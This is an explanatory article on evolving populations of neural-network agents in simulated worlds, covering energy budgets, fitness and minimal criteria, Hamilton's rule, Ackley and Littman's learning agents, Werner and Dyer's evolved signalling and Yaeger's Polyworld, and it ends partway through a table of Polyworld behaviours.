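# Evolving populations of neural-network agents in simulated worlds

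## How a simulated world selects among neural-network agents

An evolving population of neural-network agents is a computer simulation in which many individuals (agents) share an artificial world. Each agent has a small neural network that determines its actions from what it senses. Agents eat, sometimes fight or mate, reproduce and die. Children inherit their parents' networks with small random changes, so networks that help agents survive and reproduce become more common. This process of copying, random mutation and selection is called neuroevolution. In most machine learning, a program instead calculates which small adjustment to each number in the network would improve its performance.

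Researchers have built such worlds since about 1990, partly to study evolution under repeatable conditions and partly to see which behaviours emerge without anyone specifying them. The worlds may also serve as a model for populations of AI systems. The obvious alternative model is an older kind of artificial life, in which computer programs copy themselves in memory, as in Tierra.

### The controller and its genome

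*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) used a very small neural network as the controller for each agent, a simulated version of a wheeled robot four centimetres tall. Six sensors supply numbers between −1 and 1 for the distance of nearby objects and the colour of the walls, and a seventh input is constant. These inputs feed three intermediate neurons, which feed three outputs: the speed of the left wheel, the speed of the right wheel, and whether the robot shares the food it has pushed home or keeps it. Each of the controller's 33 connections has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and uses the function tanh to map the total to a value between −1 and 1.

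In an invented example, one neuron drives a wheel. A food sensor's reading of 0.8 reaches the neuron through a weight of 2, and the constant input of −1 arrives through a weight of 0.6. The sum is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and tanh(1) is about 0.76, so the wheel turns forward at about three quarters of full speed. If the sensor's weight changes from 2 to −2, the sum becomes −2.2, the output is about −0.98, and the wheel turns in reverse at nearly full speed. Behaviour depends on the weights and the surroundings together, so no single number in the network stands for "approach food", and a small change to one weight can alter behaviour a lot or not at all.

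The genome is the list of heritable values from which the program builds the controller. Waibel and colleagues gave each robot 33 genes, one per weight, and wrote each gene as eight binary digits. Mutation flipped each digit with a probability of 0.005, so a new genome of 264 digits had 1.3 changes on average. They also used crossover, which combines segments of two parents' genomes in the child, but with a probability of only 0.005 per pair. Many later simulated worlds don't use crossover. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes one in which a child gets a copy of a single parent's 2,445 weights with a little random noise added. A genome can also encode the network's wiring. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes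 how Karl Sims gave his simulated creatures one chromosome for the layout of the network and another for the shape of the body.

### What a child costs

At each time step, the program gives each agent its sensor readings, the agent's controller picks an action, and the program carries out the action and subtracts energy for it. Eating adds energy. An agent reproduces when it has enough energy and dies when it has none.

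In an example with invented numbers, an agent starts life with 60 units of energy, uses 1 per step, and gains 20 per meal. When it reaches 120, it reproduces and gives half its energy to the child, leaving both with 60. An agent that finds no food dies after 60 steps. One that finds a meal every 10 steps gains a net 10 units per meal, so it needs six meals, over 60 steps, to produce one child.

| Steps between meals | Energy left over per meal | Meals per child | Steps per child |
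|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 240 |
| 20 | 0 | never reproduces | – |

A mutation might produce an agent that eats every 8 steps. It finds only 25% more food than its neighbours, but it reproduces every 40 steps, while they reproduce every 60. If the population starts with one agent of each kind, food stays plentiful and no agents die, then after 240 steps the ordinary agents have doubled four times, to 16, and the mutants six times, to 64. After 480 steps there are 256 ordinary agents and 4,096 mutants, so the mutants make up 94% of the population.

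A small advantage in finding food becomes decisive when food is scarce. Suppose the population grows until each meal takes twice as long to find. The ordinary forager now eats every 20 steps, which replaces the energy it uses but leaves none for reproduction. The better forager eats every 16 steps and can still reproduce slowly. Since agents also die of old age or bad luck, the ordinary forager's line can only shrink.

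An agent that forages well can also die through bad luck. If it starts life where there is little food, it may starve before reproducing, and its weights are lost. Researchers therefore repeat a simulation from different random starting points, or seeds, because a behaviour seen in a single run may have arisen by chance.

Real energy budgets are much like the invented one. An agent in the world of Hamon and colleagues starts with 3 units of energy, the most it can hold. Each step uses 0.025 units and each meal adds 1, so one meal fuels 40 steps. The agent reproduces each time its energy has stayed above a threshold for 140 steps. It dies after 200 steps below the threshold or once it passes age 650, so it can have at most four children.

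### Fitness functions, minimal criteria and rewards

Nobody ranks the agents in the simulated world. Most evolutionary computing ranks them with a fitness function, a score that the experimenter defines in advance and that determines which ones reproduce. Waibel and colleagues, for example, counted food items and made a robot's chance of passing on its genome proportional to its total. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) describes this as an inversion of nature, because a candidate gets to breed for having traits that somebody chose to score, while a wild animal counts as fit because it survived and bred.

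Even when researchers select agents by a score, the environment can shape behavior that the score doesn't specify. Floreano and Keller describe round robots that researchers scored on moving efficiently through a looping maze without collisions. The score didn't specify a direction of travel, but the best robots in every population drove with their better-equipped side forward because robots going the other way hit corners. They also settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots ran into walls.

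Under a minimal criterion, any agent that meets a set threshold may reproduce, and the program gives no extra reward for exceeding it. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, trace the idea to 2010, when Lehman and Stanley added such a threshold to an algorithm that searched for novel behaviour, for instance that a robot must stay inside its maze. They tested the effect of strictness in Chromaria, a world where a creature must find ground that matches its colours and plant itself there. They ran it with required matches of 75%, 87.5% and 95%, and also with no requirement. Evolution stagnated when the criterion was very strict or absent, and kept producing orderly variety only at intermediate levels. The choice of threshold therefore has large effects, even in worlds where it is implicit in an energy budget.

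Dropping the score does not remove competition, either. The 120-unit threshold described above is a minimal criterion, or pass mark, but the better foragers still took over because they passed it more often and ate food that others needed. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, likewise treat fitness in nature as a by-product of a minimal criterion. Chromaria is unusual because its designers deliberately removed competition, using a queue that gives every successful planter a turn to reproduce.

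*Genesis* (2026) presents a platform with no fitness function and claims that virtually every evolutionary algorithm relies on one. That seems right for evolution as an engineering tool. The paper also claims that no earlier work had measured what happens when fitness is completely removed. This is hard to reconcile with the Chromaria runs in which every agent reproduced, or with the world of Hamon and colleagues, unless a pass mark counts as fitness too.

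Reinforcement learning works on a different timescale. The experimenter attaches a numerical reward to certain events, such as picking up an apple, and a learning algorithm adjusts one network's weights during its use so that it collects more reward. This requires no death or reproduction. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), an agent hit twice by a rival's beam disappears for a set time, then returns. It collects less reward as a result, but no genome is removed from any population. An evolved agent may also adapt during its life. The controllers of Hamon and colleagues have a memory, so past observations can change what an agent does while its weights stay fixed.

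### Worlds that start over and worlds that do not

Simulations that use a fitness function usually reset the world between generations. Each generation lives for a fixed time, the program compares the agents' scores, and the next generation starts from the same initial conditions. Hamon and colleagues call such simulations episodic and explain that the resets let all candidates compete on the same time budget. Their own simulation is non-episodic, so neither the world nor the population ever resets. A child appears on its parent's cell, the population grows and shrinks, and food that one generation has eaten is missing for the next.

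This changes what selection can act on. In an episodic world, an agent can strip the ground bare in the last seconds of a trial without harming its offspring, because the program will restore everything. In a non-episodic world its children starve, so overexploitation (eating a renewable resource faster than it regrows, until it collapses) affects its lineage. Because children start out next to their parents, an agent's neighbours will often be its relatives.

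### Hamilton's rule

Relatives matter because of a result that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours a costly helpful act when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and *r* their relatedness. Suppose an agent gives away food that would have produced one child of its own, and a hungrier agent turns it into three extra children. Then *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. With *r* = 0.5 the left side is 1.5 and giving spreads. With *r* = 0.25 it is 0.75 and giving dies out. The switch comes at *r* = *c*/*b*, here one third.

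Relatedness measures how much more genetically similar two individuals are than the population average. A clone has *r* = 1, a full sibling 0.5, a cousin 0.125 and a random member of the population 0. After a successful mutant has taken over, almost every agent in a simulation may carry nearly the same weights, but a random neighbour still has *r* = 0, because helping it gives the helper's genes no advantage over anyone else's.

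Field biologists find the rule hard to test because they can seldom measure *b* and *c*. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) needed data from a long-term study to show that birds that help at another pair's nest are less likely to survive. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the values. Waibel and colleagues set *r* by varying the proportion of clones in groups of robots, and set *c*/*b* by choosing the points for shared and unshared food. Sharing spread in every combination where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*.

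### What would count as aggression, hoarding or restraint

Words like these can lead people to read too much into a moving dot, so each needs a definition that someone could check against the simulation's log.

An agent is aggressive if it uses a harmful action against other agents within reach more often than a random controller would. The comparison is needed because a network with random weights will sometimes attack by chance. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* measures aggression by how often agents fire a beam that can temporarily remove a rival, and tracks how this rate changes as food gets scarcer or as rivals are removed for longer.

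An agent hoards if it gathers or guards more than it uses while others go short. To gather a surplus, it needs somewhere to store it. Hamon and colleagues cap each agent's energy at 3 units, so an agent can store at most three meals, and the only other thing it can hoard is a patch of ground.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) counts agents as communicating only if the sender's signal correlates with what the sender observes or is about to do, and the receiver behaves differently because of the signal. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that an informative signal is not enough evidence of communication, because the receiver may be ignoring it. The natural test is to blank the signal and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

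Floreano and Keller define cooperation as an act that raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, and altruism as one that raises the recipient's fitness but lowers the helper's. Because robots can also help by accident, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares how often they helped a partner with how often they did so when they could not see the partner. Unrelated robots helped less often than this chance level, which means that they were avoiding helping.

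Restraint means leaving enough available food uneaten for it to regrow. Hamon and colleagues measure its opposite, greediness. They divide an agent's life into windows of 20 steps, then divide the number of windows in which it ate by the number in which it could see food. An agent that saw food in ten windows and ate in four scores 0.4. A low score might also mean that the agent is bad at eating, so they test the same agent with scarce and with plentiful food. If it eats readily in one setting and holds back in the other, it is at least capable of eating.

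### Supplied actions and evolved patterns

All of these measures depend on the list of actions that the designer gives the agents in advance. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can rest, move, eat, reproduce and attack. An attack kills every agent in the nine cells ahead, and the researchers can also disable attacking. Because the attack action is built in, only its use can evolve, including whether agents attack at all, whom they attack and when, and whether they then eat what the victim was carrying. A world without an attack action cannot show aggression, so the absence of attacks there is not evidence that its agents evolved to be peaceful.

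Agents do not always use an action that is available to them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), learning agents could tag a rival to remove it for 25 steps. At first they found no benefit in tagging and learned not to do it. Conflict grew later in training, after they had become so good at harvesting that the food had no time to recover.

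In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Taylor (2014) thinks that a fixed list of actions seriously limits what these worlds can produce. However long Polyworld runs, for example, its agents can only recombine the handful of behaviours its designer put in. He allows that agents can get around the list when they share resources, because each affects the others by what it eats. Agents that cannot attack can still starve their neighbours by getting to the food first.

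## The first evolving neural populations, 1990–1991

The field began with two experiments, both published in the proceedings of a 1990 workshop on artificial life. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents can learn when natural selection is their only feedback. In *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms* (1991), Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer asked whether agents would start to signal if signals helped them find mates.

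At about the same time, Stefano Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Domenico Parisi evolved small networks that searched for food, but each agent lived alone, so it could not fight, help or signal to others. Yaeger explains in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* that the program gave each agent the angle and distance to food, and that agents foraged better if they also learned to predict what they would sense after moving.

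### A world with plants, trees and carnivores

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls to bump into and carnivores that hunt them. The original paper left out many settings, including the learning rate, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) had to choose their own when they rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The numbers below are theirs.

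The grid measures 100 by 100 squares. An agent can hold 100 units of energy, and each move north, south, east or west uses 0.3, so a full agent can walk for 333 steps without food. Eating a plant restores its energy to 100 units, and eating a corpse adds 50. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50 doing so. Carnivores see six squares ahead and agents only four, so a carnivore often notices an agent first. An agent in a tree is invisible to carnivores, but it can't move until it climbs down.

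The carnivores follow fixed rules: they chase any agent in view and otherwise wander at random. Only the agents evolve.

An agent has 28 inputs. Six inputs for each of the four directions indicate how close the nearest plant, tree, wall, carnivore, other agent or empty square is. The remaining four are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant.

### How inherited evaluations train behaviour

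Natural selection gives a learner very little feedback, because the number of offspring is a single figure that is complete only when the agent's life is over. An agent's sensors supply new information at every step, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information indicates only very indirectly how well the agent is doing.

Ackley and Littman gave each agent two networks. The evaluation network turns the sensor readings into one number that rates the agent's present situation, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses moves, and learning changes its weights from their inherited values. Children inherit the weights their parents were born with, so nothing a parent learned passes to them directly.

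At each step the program subtracts the previous evaluation from the current one. If the result, *r*, is positive, the last move becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it is negative, the move becomes less likely. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write the change to the action weights θ as

Δθ = α · sign(*r*) · ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*),

where π(*a* | *x*) is the probability of choosing move *a* given the sensor readings *x*. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and α, set at 0.05, controls the size of the change. Only the sign of *r* counts, so a slight improvement has the same effect as a large one. The program can repeat the adjustment up to 20 times for a single event.

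The original rule came from Ackley and Littman's earlier paper, *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning*. Each move is a pair of binary digits. If the network chooses 10, the rule trains it towards 10 after a good result and towards the opposite, 01, after a bad one.

Suppose an agent inherits an evaluation weight of 2 on the input for "plant to the north" and zero on everything else. That input is 0.67 when the plant is three squares away and 0.83 when it is two squares away. If the agent happens to step north, the weighted input rises from 1.33 to 1.67. This raises the evaluation, so the agent becomes more likely to go north when it sees a plant there. With a weight of −2, the same step would lower the evaluation, and the agent would learn to walk away from food and probably starve. But eating the plant also lowers the first agent's evaluation, because the plant disappears.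 A workable evaluation network therefore also needs a positive weight on the energy input.

Agents that inherit harmful weights tend to die before reproducing, so selection shapes the reward itself and nobody has to write the weights. Researchers have revived this approach since 2024.

### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared populations that evolved and learned with populations that did only one of these or neither. Populations that did both survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one. However, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note, the paper gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests, so readers can't tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

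The 2026 reconstruction provides those statistics, at least for short runs. It included 4,000 trials of each kind, with the same starting conditions for every kind. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolves and learns | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learns only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
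| Fixed random networks | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Walks at random, no network | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolves only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, followed by learning alone and then evolution alone. But evolution added only 61 steps to learning's result, and populations that evolved without learning died out sooner than agents that wandered at random. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't explain this last result. The short trials probably explain much of evolution's poor performance, since selection needs many generations to accumulate improvements, while learning starts at birth.

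Learning helped even in populations whose evaluation networks were random and never improved, probably because a trial continued for as long as any agent was alive. An agent whose evaluation network happened to be good could learn to eat and keep the trial going after agents with worse networks had starved.

The type of controller mattered more than whether it evolved. When the reconstruction replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that both evolved and learned lasted 1,277 steps on average. Populations with rule lists that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than populations with neural networks that both evolved and learned. So these trials support the original ranking at the top of the table, but they are weak evidence about what evolution achieves over a long period.

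### The Baldwin effect and shielding

The only long-run case is a well-adapted population that Ackley and Littman ran for more than three million steps, until it went extinct. They linked its success to the Baldwin effect and its extinction to what they called shielding.

The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning on the direction of evolution, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated it in a model without a simulated world. Each organism has 20 connections and gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly. Each gene can fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it open for the organism to set by guessing.

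If every gene were fixed at random, only about one organism in a million would have the right combination. An organism with 19 of the 20 correct would do no better than one with none, so selection could not build the combination gradually. An organism with ten genes fixed correctly and ten left open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on each guess, so it succeeds about 62% of the time within the 1,000 guesses the model allows. Organisms that succeed sooner have more offspring, and an organism with fewer open genes tends to succeed sooner. Over the generations, correct fixed genes therefore replace many of the open ones, and organisms are born with much of what their ancestors had to discover.

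In Ackley and Littman's long-lived population, approaching plants became innate. At first, agents learned to do it because their evaluation networks gave high values to being near plants. Later, agents were born with action networks that already moved them towards food. To look for this change in the genes, Ackley and Littman compared how fast three groups of genes changed: those that affected the evaluation of plants, those that affected movement towards plants, and some that had no function. Mutations in the functionless genes spread or vanish by chance, so selection must be preserving any gene that changes more slowly. Early on, selection preserved the evaluation genes most strongly. Later it preserved the action genes, and the evaluation genes were freer to drift.

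Shielding can follow from that drift. When agents are born with good behaviour, selection has less effect on the evaluation network, because an agent with a bad one still does well. For example, an agent that flees from carnivores from birth may have an evaluation network that gives them a high value, but rarely get near enough to one for this to matter. Such mutations can then accumulate in a population that may look healthy for a long time. But agents learn from the faulty evaluations throughout their lives, so their good inborn behaviour can deteriorate with experience.

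This explanation is plausible, and the gene comparison gives some support to its first half. But it describes only one population, and others might have died out for other reasons. The 2026 trials can't settle the question because they stopped after 2,000 steps, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave both effects to future work.

### Signals that led males to mates

Werner and Dyer's agents had only one task, which was to find a mate. They didn't need to eat, and they didn't learn during their lives. Their world was a 200-by-200 grid whose opposite edges joined, with 800 females and 800 males. Females couldn't move, but they could see males within two squares and emit signals. Males could move and turn, but they were blind and sensed only the signal from a nearby female. When a male reached a female's square, the two mated, and their children inherited a mixture of both parents' genes with some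 mutations. New agents replaced old ones, so the population stayed the same size.

All the networks began with random weights, so the first signals had no agreed meaning and males responded to them haphazardly. Males that stood still or turned in circles hardly ever met a female, while those that walked straight covered more ground, mated more often and came to dominate the population. Walking straight is about the best strategy for a male that ignores signals.

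Signals could help a male find females much faster than walking in a straight line. One square in 50 held a female, so a male walking straight would meet one about every 50 squares. With perfect directions from the females he passed, he could reach any female within two squares on either side of his path. That strip is five squares wide, so he would find a female about every ten squares he advanced, not counting detours.

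Signaling is harder to start, because it helps only if the female's signal depends on where the male is and the male responds correctly. Random networks can meet both conditions by chance. A female with random weights may emit one signal when a male is on her left and another when he is on her right. If a male happens to turn the correct way in response, both will mate more often. Their children inherit both tendencies, and selection can then refine them. Werner and Dyer observed a progression of this general kind, with each stage of the population better at finding mates than the one before.

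Two findings suggest that the signals carried information. First, the males had no other way to sense where a female was, so when they did better than straight walkers they must have been using what they heard. Second, different groups evolved different codes, which Werner and Dyer called dialects, and males did so much worse with females of another dialect that the dialects acted as a barrier to mating. The dialect would have made no difference if males had responded to any sound in the same way. In further runs, Werner and Dyer divided the world with a barrier that let a few agents through, and a separate dialect could survive behind it indefinitely despite these migrants.

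This was an unusually favourable setting for communication. A male and a female who meet both have offspring, so neither gains by misleading the other. The designers also made the sexes depend on each other by letting only one see and only the other move. The result shows that evolution can create a shared code from random networks when both sides benefit from it. It provides little evidence about whether agents will remain honest when they compete for the same food. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) later helped to investigate that question.

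Even without deception, signalling depends on the environment. *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World* systematically varied environmental conditions. Warnings about predators evolved often if predators significantly affected survival and a warning could make a hunt fail. Signals about food were most likely when food was hard to find but plentiful at each site, so that a caller lost little by sharing. Signalling also evolved more easily when parents came from the same neighbourhood and their children stayed there. Neighbours then tend to be relatives, so Hamilton's rule may explain part of this.

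### What the experiments left untested

By the early 1990s, researchers had good reason to believe that selection could produce useful behaviour, a working reward and a simple signalling code without a programmer specifying any of them. They also knew that their simulated worlds were sparse. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists an American project on evolving communication in neural networks that began in August 1991. Its plans included several species, learning, metabolism, more complex terrain, and better tools for working out what the evolved dialects meant.

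The largest gap was conflict between agents of the same kind. Ackley and Littman's carnivores were dangerous but did not evolve, so they couldn't become better hunters if the agents became better at escaping. Werner and Dyer's agents could not harm one another. Neither experiment could therefore show whether evolved agents would attack their own kind for food, or how their victims would evolve in response.

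The second gap was that the experiment was hard to repeat. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe their version of Ackley and Littman's world, which came more than three decades after the original, as the first to be fully specified and openly available. Before that, anyone who wanted to check the report of the long-lived population had to guess the settings that produced it.

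## Polyworld, from 1994

In 1994 Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, described Polyworld, a simulated world in which evolving agents can kill one another and eat the carcasses. Predators and prey belong to the same evolving population, so better attacks and better defences can both spread.

Yaeger wanted to see whether behaviour that a zoologist would recognise could appear without anyone programming it. He also thought that evolving nervous systems in an ecology might lead to artificial intelligence, though he ranked his own agents no higher than the simplest animals.

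The world is a flat plane where food appears at random places. The experimenter can divide the plane with barriers. Agents are simple coloured shapes that move freely instead of jumping between squares, and they must overlap to mate or fight.

### From pixels to actions

At each step the program draws the scene from every agent's point of view as a 22-by-22-pixel picture. It keeps only the row just above the middle, since agents never leave the ground, and blends those pixels into as many values as the agent has visual neurons. An agent typically has between 1 and 16 neurons for each of red, green and blue, depending on its genes. An agent with one green neuron can tell only how green the whole view is, but having 16 lets it tell where the green is. Extra neurons use extra energy.

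Food is bright green. An agent looks redder the more strongly it is trying to fight and bluer the more strongly it is trying to mate, and one of its genes sets its shade of green. An agent could therefore see an attacker coming, but its network has no built-in meaning for any colour. Harmless agents could evolve to match the green of dangerous ones, although Yaeger had not seen this happen.

The network also receives the agent's health and a random number. Each of its seven output neurons controls one action.

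| Output | Effect |
|---|---|
| Eat | Takes energy from food that the agent overlaps |
| Mate | Produces a child with an overlapping agent that is also trying to mate |
| Fight | Reduces the health of an overlapping agent |
| Move | Moves the agent forward |
| Turn | Rotates the agent |
| Focus | Sets the width of its view, typically from 20 to 120 degrees |
| Light | Sets the brightness of the front of its body |

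An agent eats, mates or fights only when the activity of the neuron for that behavior passes a threshold. Mating happens only if both agents are trying to mate, but an agent can attack another that isn't fighting. The damage depends on the product of the attacker's fighting activity, health, strength and size, so a small or half-starved attacker does little harm.

Every action uses energy. A strong agent uses energy faster whatever it does, and a large one uses more energy to move. But strength and size both help in fights, and a large agent can store more energy.

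### Why killing pays

Yaeger gave each agent two stores of energy, health energy and food-value energy. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only health energy. When an agent's health energy reaches zero, it dies and the program turns it into a piece of food that contains its remaining food-value energy.

If an agent has 80 units of health and 80 units of food in separate stores, an attacker that removes all its health gets a carcass worth 80 units of food. If the agent had only one store, the attacker would have to empty it to kill the agent, leaving nothing to eat. Separate stores therefore allow agents to live by predation, and selection determines how much they rely on it.

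### Learning without feedback

Each neuron has an activity between 0 and 1. The connections change throughout the agent's life by Hebbian learning, a rule that takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Connections grow when the neurons at both ends are active together. After each step, the weight *s* of a connection changes by

Δ*s* = η (*a*ᵢ − 0.5)(*a*ⱼ − 0.5),

where *a*ⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron at the start of the step, *a*ᵢ is the activity of the receiving neuron at the end, and η is the learning rate, typically between 0 and 0.2.

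With η at 0.1, a sender at 0.8 and a receiver at 0.9, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012. If the sender is at 0.2 instead, the weight falls by the same amount. Two nearly silent neurons also strengthen their connection, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the agent is eating well or starving. Ackley and Littman's agents learned from an inherited evaluation of their situation, but Polyworld's agents learn whatever correlations they encounter. Selection has to produce wiring that makes this kind of learning useful.

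### Genes for wiring statistics

An early version of Polyworld had one gene for every possible connection, which meant 40,000 genes for a network of 200 neurons. Yaeger replaced this scheme with a much shorter genome that describes the network statistically and contains no connection weights.

The internal neurons come in groups, typically between one and five, and each group contains some neurons that excite others and some that inhibit them. For each pair of groups, three kinds of gene describe the wiring:

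- Connection density is the fraction of possible connections that exist. If 8 neurons connect to 12 others with a density of 0.25, there are 24 connections out of a possible 96.
- Topological distortion determines how orderly the connections are. At 0, neighbouring neurons connect to neighbouring neurons, and at 1 the connections are random.
- Learning rate is the η in the formula above. At 0 the connections never change.

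Each of these has a separate value for the four combinations of exciting and inhibiting neurons, so a pair of internal groups needs 12 genes. With *N* internal groups, the whole wiring scheme and the body together take

12*N*² + 232*N* + 1,026

genes. For *N* = 4 this is 192 + 928 + 1,026 = 2,146 genes, which can describe a network of up to 185 neurons. Most of the large constants come from the fixed input and output neurons, whose connections need genes too.

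When a child is born, the program builds its network from these statistics, fills in random weights, and feeds the network random noise for a while so that Hebbian learning can adjust the weights. Two agents with identical genomes can therefore have somewhat different networks. A child in Polyworld inherits only a mixture of its two parents' tendencies to grow certain kinds of network, whereas in the fixed-weight worlds described earlier, a successful controller passes to the next generation almost intact.

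Eight more genes control traits other than wiring: size, strength, top speed, shade of green, mutation rate, number of crossover points, lifespan, and the share of energy the agent gives each child.

### Getting a population started

Most random networks don't eat or mate often enough to keep a population alive. Until a population can sustain itself, Polyworld relies on a fitness function, which Yaeger calls ad hoc. It gives agents credit for eating, mating, moving, living out their lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. When the population falls below a minimum, the program adds a new agent, which may be random, the child of two past high scorers or, rarely, a copy of the best agent so far.

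Once births keep up with deaths, the program stops adding agents and the score no longer affects who reproduces. Some populations sustained themselves from the start and never needed the score. Others never became self-sustaining, and Yaeger counted those simulations as failures. He describes behaviour only from the successes and doesn't say what proportion of simulations succeeded, so his catalogue is little help in estimating how likely a new simulation is to produce the behaviours he lists.

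Computing speed also limited how many simulations he could run. A simulation of about 300 agents, each with up to 200 neurons, took 13 seconds per step on a Silicon Graphics workstation, or about a week for 500 generations.

### Joggers, edge runners and dervishes

Yaeger reports four recurring kinds of population, which he calls species because their members behave alike. He had not compared their genomes.

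The frenetic joggers were the first population to sustain itself. Their world had no barriers, and an agent that left by one edge came back at the opposite one. Joggers ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and they bumped into enough food and partners to survive without needing to see.

The edge runners circled the boundary of the world. Agents moving along a line meet more often than agents roaming a plane, and runners that died left food along the route. Some found mates by running slightly faster or slower than the rest, some by running in the opposite direction, and some by stopping. In his notes to *Polyworld Movies*, a collection of recordings, Yaeger describes edge runners that evolved to run until near the end of their lives, then stop and produce three or four offspring with passing runners.

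These edge runners succeeded partly because Yaeger had capped the number of agents to keep the simulation manageable. They bred fast enough to reach the cap, and after that, agents with other habits couldn't reproduce. A slower-breeding population might have survived if only food had limited the numbers.

The dervishes lived on a table top, where any agent that crossed the edge died at once. They turned in modest circles, which kept them away from the edge but still took them past food and mates. Long barriers divided this world, with gaps that let a few agents through. The agents on each side of a barrier tended to all fight or all refrain, which Yaeger could see from how red they were. Agents that came through a gap brought the other habit, and waves of colour spread through the population as the dominant habit changed.

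Yaeger thought this suggested Tit-For-Tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other party's last move. But he was judging from colours on a screen, and other processes could produce the same waves. Agents that fight more may leave more offspring, so that red spreads by inheritance without any agent changing its behaviour. Or agents may start to fight when they see red, whether or not anyone has attacked them. To establish Tit-For-Tat, he would have needed to record who attacked whom and whether victims then fought their attackers more than they fought other agents, and the paper contains no such measurements.

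It's also unclear how often the dervishes appeared. The 1994 paper lists all four species among the behaviours seen in several simulations, but the later notes describe the dervishes' world as the only open-edged one Yaeger had run.

### The indolent cannibals

The indolent cannibals hardly moved. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them, killed them and ate the remains. In *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger recalls that for a while he got no other kind of population and began to worry.

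The cause was a flaw in how the simulation accounted for energy. Every newborn came with a good supply of energy, but none of it was taken from its parents. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units and each parent uses 5 units to mate. If the parents kill and eat the child, they get up to 100 units after using 10, plus whatever they use in the fight. They can do this repeatedly without ever looking for food.

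Yaeger fixed this by making parents supply the child's energy from their own stores. If each parent in the example now gives 50 units, eating the child returns at most the 100 units they have just given up. Mating and fighting also use energy, so the parents lose energy overall. After this change the static colonies disappeared, except for occasional outbreaks in the corners of the world, where agents that steer badly tend to get stuck.

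Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of staying put was that it gave agents a constant supply of mates, rather than the chance to eat their children. The same kind of population evolved even when he made carcasses worthless as food. In his later notes, he describes the cannibals as more like lazy maters.

The two findings fit together if the free energy mattered mostly to the children who received it. A child that starts with 100 units, none of them taken from its parents, can live on them for a while, and if it stays where it was born, it is surrounded by potential mates. It can reproduce before it runs out, and each of its children also starts with 100 units. Such a lineage needs very little food, but it needs mates nearby. This explanation assumes that parents still gave up no energy at birth when Yaeger removed the food from carcasses, but the paper doesn't make the order of events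 clear.

The colonies depended on an accounting error, and eating the dead wasn't the main benefit to the agents. That they killed and ate their young therefore doesn't show that natural selection favours aggression or that crowding leads to cannibalism. Yaeger doesn't report whether the agents still killed one another once carcasses were worthless, which would help show whether they had been fighting for food.

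The same kind of error can affect any simulated world with an energy budget. Selection acts on the rules the program applies, including any the designer wrote by mistake. One safeguard is to add up all the energy that enters and leaves the world. Polyworld plots a running comparison of food energy in and out, which should settle at zero if the world conserves energy. Removing suspected benefits one at a time, as Yaeger did with the carcasses, shows more about why a behaviour persists than watching it for longer.

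### Fleeing, fighting back and following

In later simulations the agents' behaviour was too varied to sort into species. Yaeger lists six things that individual agents did.

| Behaviour | What the agents did | Where he saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual response | Sped up when they saw something | More than one simulation |
| Fleeing | Sped up when attacked | More than one simulation |
| Fighting back | Fought when attacked | More than one simulation |
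| Grazing | Slowed down on reaching food | More than one simulation, but only a few instances |
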